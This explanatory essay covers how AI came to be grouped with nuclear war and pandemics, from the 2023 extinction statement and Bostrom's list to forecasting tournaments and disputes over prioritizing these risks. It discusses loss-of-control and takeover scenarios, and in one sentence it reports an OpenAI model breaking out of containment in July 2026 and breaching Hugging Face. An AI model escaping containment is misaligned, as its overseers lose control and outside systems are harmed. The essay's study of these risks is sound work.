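# What grouping AI with nuclear war and pandemics does to risk prioritization

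## How AI came to be listed with nuclear war and pandemics

Since 2023, scientists, company executives and governments have often grouped artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear war and pandemics. The best-known example is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples of those risks.

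More than 350 people signed at first, according to Kevin Roose's New York Times report that day, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The number later passed 500, according to *Dan Hendrycks*, TIME's profile of the Center's director. The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did any of Meta's executives.

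Some of the signatories had made their careers working on the older dangers. Angela Kane had been the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Alan Robock is a climate scientist, and Bill McKibben is a climate campaigner. For *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Fortune, 2023), David Meyer asked McKibben why he had signed, given that the statement might draw attention away from the climate. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that people would deal with at least one such danger in time. He gave a reason for adding AI to the list but did not estimate how large its danger is compared with the older ones.

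The Center wanted a short statement to open up discussion of the most severe risks, because experts found it hard to voice concern about them. It also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that people who took those risks seriously would learn how many others did too, and would know that the others knew. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was deliberately short so that it could unite people who disagreed about what would go wrong and what to do about it. He said a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

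That breadth came with vagueness. The signatories endorsed no probability, date, budget or remedy. The word "alongside" puts AI on a list of priorities but does not rank it. A city can make both flood defenses and road safety priorities without believing that floods and car crashes kill equally many people.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day, went further with the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The phrase "on scale with" is ambiguous. It could compare only how bad the outcomes would be, which would make the headline almost true by definition, since nothing kills more people than extinction. It could also take likelihood into account, which would make it a strong claim that the signatories had not made. Reporters mostly passed on the stronger version. Roose wrote that the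 signatories wanted society to consider AI a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars", and *Existential risk*, a report on the technology news site The Decoder, said they were calling for people to take extreme AI risks "as seriously as nuclear war".

### The lists before 2023

The grouping is about two decades older than the statement. *Existential Risks*, published by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in March 2002, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. Bostrom ranked the sudden disasters that might do this, roughly by how probable he thought each was. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear holocaust second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off third. A badly programmed superintelligence,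 meaning a machine far more intelligent than people that pursues the wrong goals, came fourth, and a genetically engineered pathogen came fifth. He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

Bostrom grouped such different dangers together for a practical reason. Societies learn to handle ordinary dangers by trial and error, but they can't learn from their own extinction. He added that protection against extinction benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, so markets will probably supply too little of it.

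Bostrom's test was also stricter than the 2023 wording. It excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because humanity would survive it. It also excluded past epidemics, and he named influenza, smallpox and the Black Death among the disasters that had not changed the long-term fate of the species. The looser phrase in the extinction statement, "societal-scale risks", covers pandemics of every kind. The signatories thus list AI, which they describe only by its worst outcome, extinction, beside two dangers that vary in scale and that humanity would survive in most cases.

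Universities and foundations then built institutions around such lists. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped found Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In its announcement, the university named biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI as the fields in which technology might threaten the species. The founders thought these risks shared an origin in human technology, so asteroids were not included. Price conceded that some of the ideas could seem like science fiction, but he thought it an additional danger if they stayed outside "serious" investigation for that reason. He hoped that basing the centre at Cambridge would give them academic respectability. From early on, then, listing unfamiliar dangers with familiar ones helped people take the unfamiliar ones seriously.

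The Global Challenges Foundation publishes a yearly survey of such dangers. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) has chapters on weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI. "Global catastrophic risk" is a broader category than Bostrom's, covering very great harm on a world scale whether or not humanity survives.

### One clock, several threats

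The Doomsday Clock goes beyond listing AI with other dangers by combining them into a single setting, with midnight standing for apocalypse. In 1945 Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with researchers from the University of Chicago who had worked on the first atomic bombs. The Bulletin created the Clock in 1947. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now sets it each year by weighing nuclear war, climate change and what it calls disruptive technologies, including biotechnology and AI. On 27 January 2026 the board announced a setting of 85 seconds to midnight (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). That was the closest to midnight ever and four seconds closer than the year before, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

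The Doomsday Clock's single setting cannot show how much each threat contributed to it. If nuclear danger eased while the danger from AI grew, the hands might stay where they were, and someone who saw only the setting would conclude that nothing had happened. The board discusses each threat separately in the accompanying text, and its account of AI there differs a good deal from the extinction statement. The board worries that the United States, Russia and China are building AI into their armed forces, that AI will feed disinformation, and that somebody will use it to design pathogens against which people have no defense, but it does not mention a machine escaping human control.

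The Bulletin had published a doubt about the statement on the day the Center released it. Sara Goudarzi (2023) wrote that AI, unlike a tsunami, is made by people, who could put the brakes on if they are so afraid of it. She also suspected that the loudest voices were not the ones describing the technology's current abilities most clearly.

### The list in American law

Governments have written similar lists, but AI often enters them later than one would expect. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022, as part of the annual defense act and five months before the extinction statement. In the U.S. Code, its examples of global catastrophic and existential threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and threats "arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The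 definition does not mention artificial intelligence by name. Congress also defined existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom had, as the potential for human extinction alone.

In its explanatory report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs called AI "one potential emerging risk", with its abuse in mind. The committee cited the Global Challenges Foundation's 2021 survey, so the idea of listing AI among catastrophic risks can be traced from that survey's table of contents to a US Senate report.

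The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment, and RAND, a policy research organization, did the work at a research center it runs for the department. In RAND's (2024) list of the six threats it studied, AI had its own entry in place of "emerging technologies," and synthetic biology had moved under pandemics. AI comes first because the list is alphabetical.

The work of Congress and RAND is good evidence that listing risks together need not obscure the differences between them. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, as introduced, called for separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences wherever experts could credibly make them. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* gives both estimates for each risk where the researchers found that feasible. Readers can use the assessment to compare the dangers, which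 they can't do from the statutory list or the Doomsday Clock alone.

### Risk, marginal value, category and analogy

The two figures that the senators asked for are the two halves of the usual definition:

risk = probability × harm

Harm here combines how many people a disaster would affect and how badly it would affect each person. Multiplying harm by probability gives expected harm, so a rare disaster that kills billions can count as much as a likelier one that kills millions.

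Somebody with money to spend needs a further quantity, because a large risk is not always one that money can reduce. Marginal value is the expected harm that the next unit of money would prevent:

marginal value = probability × harm × share of the risk removed per unit of money

The same amount of money can reduce one risk much more than another of equal size, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that danger A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people this century, and that danger B has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 80 million. Each risk comes to 8 million expected deaths, so they tie on a list ordered by risk. Now suppose that the next billion dollars would remove 0.1 percent of A or 1 percent of B. It would prevent 8,000 expected deaths if spent on A and 80,000 if spent on B. If there were a promising but neglected line of research on A, the money could easily prevent more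 expected deaths there instead. Bostrom made a related point in 2002, writing that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if human action can make a real difference to its probability.

Using the same numbers, someone who mixes up the two dangers and multiplies B's probability by A's harm would get 800 million expected deaths, a hundred times the true figure for either. This error is a form of conflation, or treating unlike things as one.

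People on both sides of the debate tend to overlook the difference between putting two things in the same category and drawing an analogy between them. Things are usually categorized together because they share some property, such as the power to kill a large part of humanity, while an analogy claims that one thing works like another, so that a remedy for one may suit the other. Neither claim implies the other. Asteroids and nuclear war both appear in the American statute, but a non-proliferation treaty would not protect anyone from asteroids. Conversely, Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, borrowed a safety standard for AI from commercial aviation, which is not considered a threat to the species. He estimated that airlines have about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and treated that as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that might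 end the species.

In the Center's press release, the statement groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Hendrycks adds analogies between them. He said that people needed the conversations "that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb", and that the world had cooperated against nuclear risks and should make the same effort on AI. A week earlier, Roose reported, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI executives had proposed an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But people who accept the grouping do not always take their analogy from it. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction warning in her State of the Union speech in September 2023 and called for a global panel on AI similar to the Intergovernmental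 Panel on Climate Change, although the statement does not mention climate change.

The grouping could therefore distort both how much officials spend on each danger and which rules they copy. Officials who see the three dangers listed together may give them similar shares of money and attention, or assume that one is as likely as another, although the value of additional spending differs widely among them. They may also assume that the dangers work alike and adapt rules or institutions from arms control or disease control to AI, which does not work like a warhead or a virus. The obvious precedent is "weapons of mass destruction", an official category that put unlike weapons under one name and became central to the case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

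There are roughly three positions on the grouping. Price's reasoning supports it, since the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which a danger deserves serious attention, and uncertainty about AI is therefore no reason to leave it off the list. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) think the grouping misleads, because pandemics and nuclear war are pressing now, while a runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody can foresee. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) likewise puts AI's more urgent harms first when resources are short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats AI mainly as a general-purpose capability that changes how the other dangers arise, spread and interact, rather than as a separate danger.

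## The case for the grouping

Defenders of the grouping point out that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI that escaped human control could each kill a large part of humanity, including people in countries that had no part in causing it. Covid-19 never threatened the species, yet it killed more than 25 million people worldwide, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly argues that if the United States and China race to build machines far more intelligent than people and then lose control of them, all of humanity loses.

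The three dangers also leave little room for learning by trial and error, as Bostrom argued about extinction in general. People can still learn from smaller disasters. Researchers had several Covid-19 vaccines ready within a year, when most experts had expected to wait at least two. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), an OpenAI model broke out of containment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. That was at least a warning, but warnings help only if somebody acts on them. Many biosecurity specialists expected governments to overspend on pandemic defense after Covid-19 and then lose interest. By Ord's account, Britain and the United States never overspent at all.

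The last shared feature is neglect by ordinary politics. Ord estimates that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks, according to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45 percent of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and when it withdrew, nuclear experts had to leave the field. Advocates say AI safety is underfunded too. But neglect varies more than the other shared features do. In the talk where he described the collapse in nuclear funding, Ord said that extinction risk from AI had gone from a speculative academic concern to a major topic of global governance in 16 months.

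### Big bang, low bar

These resemblances alone don't show that anyone should act on a danger as uncertain as AI. Price argues that people should, in response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Price begins with two everyday examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. Doctors and judges therefore demand different amounts of evidence before they act. Price then argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He shortens this to "big bang, low bar" and hopes the phrase will become as familiar as "correlation is not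 causation".

The principle can be put as an inequality. Suppose that looking into a danger costs *c*, that the disaster would do harm *H* with probability *p*, and, to keep things simple, that looking into it would be enough to prevent it. Then it is worth doing whenever

*p* > *c* / *H*

If investigating a possible disaster uses money that would otherwise save 80 lives, a disaster that would kill 8,000 people deserves an inquiry once its probability passes 1 in 100. For a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people, the threshold is 1 in 100 million.

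People can set the bar for a familiar danger from experience, as airlines do with cockpit checklists, but they can't do that for a new one, so Price offers rules of thumb. Decision makers should listen to the experts, not doubt them because the message is unwelcome, and expect people with something to lose to attack the experts' motives. His example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the rubber seals in its booster rockets had warned that the seals could fail in the cold. NASA officials said they were appalled by the recommendation to delay, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100.

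The last step is that people who want to dismiss a catastrophic danger need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing it would be far more harmful than wrongly investigating it. For Price, disagreement among well-qualified scientists is enough to keep the question of AI open, and he says the argument doesn't settle which of them are right.

Price himself raises the obvious objection that if the probability needed to justify attention keeps falling as the harm grows, anyone can demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. The *Challenger* figures show how quickly it becomes a problem. If a risk of 1 in 100,000 was tolerable for a crew of seven, the same expected loss of life for 8 billion people would require a risk of about 1 in 100 trillion, and almost nothing could be ruled out at that level.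 The limit of 1 in 10 million that Price borrowed from the airlines is far less strict. He replies that people have to judge a warning partly by the expertise of whoever gives it, and that in any case the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that the principle still depends on estimates, or at least on trust in the people who make them.

Price's argument is about whether a danger meets a threshold. It doesn't rank the dangers that do, and neither does the word "alongside" in the extinction statement.

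AI experts seem to keep the two questions apart as well. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because these figures add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of the experts must have held both views. The views are consistent if these experts think the danger is serious enough to warrant concern but smaller than the people warning most loudly about it believe. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But when researchers had to name their greatest worry in the survey behind Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 percent named extinction,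 which was not among the top ten concerns.

### One list, a hundredfold difference

Dangers on the same list can differ widely in probability. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe, in roughly Bostrom's sense, over the following hundred years. He put it at 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Someone who accepts these estimates will want all three on the list, although the first is a hundred times the last.

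Ord told readers to treat the numbers as rough, since each could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure is three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, the AI risk is still about 11 times the nuclear risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary by a researcher at Convergence Analysis, questions whether anyone can be that precise about such events. It also points out that Ord does not make clear whether the AI figure covers only a machine that seizes control or also people who deliberately misuse a machine that obeys them.

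Ord rated nuclear war so low because scientists know of no way in which an all-out war with present arsenals would lead to extinction, and because he found no solid account of how it could permanently end civilization. In his 2024 talk he said that nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race, while pandemic and AI risk had changed in no clear direction. He kept the published figures because he had rounded them and none had changed much.

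These odds say nothing about where the next dollar should go. Suppose that a sum of money would remove 0.1 percent of the nuclear risk, and that the same sum spent on AI would remove only 0.001 percent of the AI risk:

nuclear war: 1/1,000 × 0.1% = 1 in a million

AI: 1/10 × 0.001% = 1 in a million

Either way, the money lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. The two choices are therefore equally good, though a donor who looked only at Ord's odds would give everything to AI. If the money could remove 0.01 percent of the AI risk, spending it on AI would be ten times better, and if it could remove only 0.0001 percent, spending it on nuclear risk would be ten times better. On Ord's odds, a dollar does more good against nuclear war only if the share of the nuclear risk it removes is more than a hundred times the share of the AI risk it would remove. This could happen, for instance,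 if a field that has just lost nearly half its funding has excellent unfunded projects. Whether it does depends on facts about research, diplomacy and engineering.

### Forecasts of all three

Ord's odds are one person's judgment. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 forecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were specialists in one of the dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They forecast alone, then in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the participants, so the institute rewarded them for predicting each other's answers.

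Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's. "Catastrophe" here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 |
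|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |

If the two kinds of pandemic are added together, the order is different in every column. Ord ranks AI first, then pandemics, then nuclear war. For extinction, the superforecasters rank AI first, then nuclear war, then pandemics. For catastrophe, they rank nuclear war first, then AI, then pandemics. Ord's extinction estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is only about five times theirs. An official who wants to rank the three therefore has to decide first whether to count only extinction or any disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people.

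Specialists were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI. The median AI expert gave it a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of causing extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups came closest on nuclear war. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters were slightly more worried about natural pandemics (1 percent) than biologists and other biorisk experts were (0.85 percent). People who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general.

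The institute also asked people how they would divide an imaginary extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI one. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, the superforecasters, in the survey after the tournament, put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, which would fit the arithmetic above. A simpler explanation is the wording of the questions, which could account for most of the difference. The $10,000 question concerned existential risk, where the superforecasters ranked AI first, and the $50 billion question concerned catastrophic risk, where they ranked nuclear war first.

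Some of those forecasts have proved inaccurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled when it was written. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. The superforecasters had also said that if AI able to replace human labor cheaply arrived by 2070, they would raise their estimate of extinction from AI from 0.225 percent to 1 percent. So they would presumably give a higher estimate today, though nobody can tell by how much.

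*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI, run in May and June 2026 with the same definition of catastrophe. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert sees a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work, the median is 10 percent for an AI catastrophe and 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause. The institute also computed AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was about 30 percent with slow progress and 67 percent with rapid progress. Most of the experts thus expect AI to be one large danger among several if progress is slow, and to outweigh all the others combined if it is rapid. The institute did not ask about nuclear war and pandemics separately, so the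 2022 tournament is still the better source for comparing the three.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised) reports that, as of March 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5 percent for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 of the 5 points. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses distrust of all such aggregates. It instead offers figures it calls poorly thought-out, which are 50 percent for AI, 1 percent for an engineered pandemic and 0.3 percent for nuclear war, the same order as Ord's but with AI even further ahead.

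Other recent surveys cover only AI, and comparing their headline numbers with the tournament's can be misleading. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2026 study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent, even with rapid progress. But the MIT study defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, while the institute's definition required more than 800 million deaths.

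### Are the numbers only guesses?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not use such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic. Insurers count past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI or of anything much like it. Astronomers can calculate the odds of a giant asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how societies develop and control AI. That leaves personal judgment, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

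Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough to justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons, because records built on elections and wars don't show who overstates the risk of extinction. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One reports it accurately, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent and so exaggerates the chance of anything rarer. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before their scores reliably showed which was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect overstatement, among them that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up the subject.

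There is good evidence that people's answers about AI depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. The median estimate among 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a nearly identical question was about 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for AI able to do people's work moved by more than 69 years when the survey described it as full automation of labor. Commenters on an announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction fell by six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds ("1 in ...") instead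 of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters would probably be less easily swayed, but the institute had not tested them.

Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to go on either. Managers and officials constantly have to act on rough, contested judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. Molly Hickman of Metaculus answers Narayanan and Kapoor directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that words such as "negligible" hide disagreements that numbers reveal. Nuclear war, like AI, has few past cases to draw on, since countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, yet hardly anyone concludes that officials should ignore forecasts of nuclear escalation. Hickman's best example is the Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, which stood at 34 percent on 15 December 2021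 and rose to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

The nuclear comparison is good up to a point. Physicists know what a warhead does, so at least the harm in a nuclear forecast rests on science, whereas with AI both the harm and its probability are conjecture. The Ukraine example is weaker, because that question was settled within three months. Hickman also suggests trusting people who have been right about short-range questions on AI, but the institute's later results from the 2022 tournament showed almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and views on long-range risk.

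How serious the objection is depends on what the numbers are used for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Even the skeptics' figure is 12,000 times Price's limit of 1 in 10 million, so they would have to be overestimating the danger by more than that factor for it to fall below his limit. The public's answers changed by an even larger factor when the question format changed, so such an error is possible, but it would be surprising from people who had spent weeks on the subject. An official dividing a budget has much less room for error, since a tenfold error in the superforecasters' extinction forecast for either AI or nuclear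 war would be enough to put nuclear war ahead of AI.

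## The case that the grouping misleads

Somebody could accept every forecast from the 2022 tournament and still object to grouping AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Critics argue that AI is less urgent than those dangers, that its harms would build up slowly, that warnings about it benefit the companies that issue them, and that fear produces bad laws. These objections rest on different claims, and people who share one sometimes want opposite policies.

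### Is extinction from AI urgent?

On the day the Center published the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the executives who signed believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. If the executives instead thought that runaway AI would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee, they should put more pressing dangers first, such as Covid-19, which was still spreading, and nuclear war, which the war in Ukraine had made an imminent threat.

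The three also wrote that any harm a rogue AI might cause is far more likely to come from a "rogue human" with AI's help, and much sooner. Such a person needs only a capable tool, while a rogue machine would need goals of its own and the freedom to pursue them. They still wanted institutions that would reduce today's AI risks and be ready for new ones. Whether talk of extinction has drawn money and attention away from present harms is a separate question.

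The dilemma leaves out the time that preparation takes. If a city expects a great flood in ten years and its barrier will take ten years to build, work has to start today. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes a similar argument in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make a superintelligent AI safe. Lazar and colleagues could answer that nobody can design safeguards for a machine that depends on an unforeseen discovery. That is a fair point about technical safeguards, but governments could still set up testing and emergency plans.

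By September 2026 some people inside the companies had moved closer to accepting the first half of the dilemma. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", TheWrap reported. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Amodei still rejects the conclusion that Lazar and colleagues thought must follow. In a November essay that Lifland quotes, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

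In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that futurists have been telling stories about self-improving machines since the 1960s. But not knowing how to build something is weak evidence about when somebody will build it. For example, the tournament's superforecasters had thought AI's 2025 mathematics result very unlikely.

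### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan has since developed a fuller theory with Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They use the word to mean that people can stay in control of AI, and that its effects will take decades because companies must first turn new methods into products and other organizations must then adopt them. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

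Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns what happens if policymakers are wrong about AI. Officials who confine advanced AI to a few companies may help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, they will have concentrated the market for no good reason. Spreading AI widely suits a normal technology but could release an uncontrollable system. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the normal case as their median expectation, and they would center policy on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm.

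In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make their most direct objection to putting AI beside nuclear war. They argue that a runaway AI is a speculative risk, whereas everyone knows that nuclear war can happen. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further research could settle the matter, as with YR4, an asteroid that seemed to have a chance of hitting Earth.

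Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project reject the distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that forecasts of nuclear war and of AI catastrophe differ only in degree. They point out that the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and that two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. They add that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it were certainly absent.

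The distinction is more useful for deciding how to spend money than whether to spend it. When astronomers spot a threatening asteroid, they should first buy telescope time, because more observation may soon show that it doesn't need to be deflected. Observation could not rule out nuclear war in the same way. If runaway AI resembles the asteroid, governments should pay for research before they impose costly restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal.

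The journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal, and he thought that abilities which surprise even its developers justify extraordinary government action. In a May 2026 reply, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that people will misuse AI, but they expected restrictions to delay this only briefly. Nuclear non-proliferation is partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas freely downloadable AI models are only months behind the best ones. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather fund defenses that work wherever an attack comes from, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of synthetic biology orders. Such screening would also help against a pathogen designed without AI, so a government could fund it without having to choose between AI and pandemics.

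Narayanan's position has since become more specific. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does, he denied that superintelligence is close. He thinks people stay in control because they still do the work between the tasks they delegate. That control could break down if AI improved itself in a closed loop with no people involved, and he considers regulating that loop better than limiting computing power. In 2023 he and his co-authors had tied runaway AI to an advance that nobody could anticipate, whereas a closed loop is something regulators could look for.

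Critics of the normal-technology view think it is already becoming outdated. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035, but says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be.

Most of this dispute is about what will happen rather than what matters. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. The study paired optimists with pessimists and found that the two sides contradicted each other in 82 percent of pairs, compared with 37 percent for arguments about jobs. The disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs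 about causes. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, but Lazar and Lifland seem to disagree in the same way.

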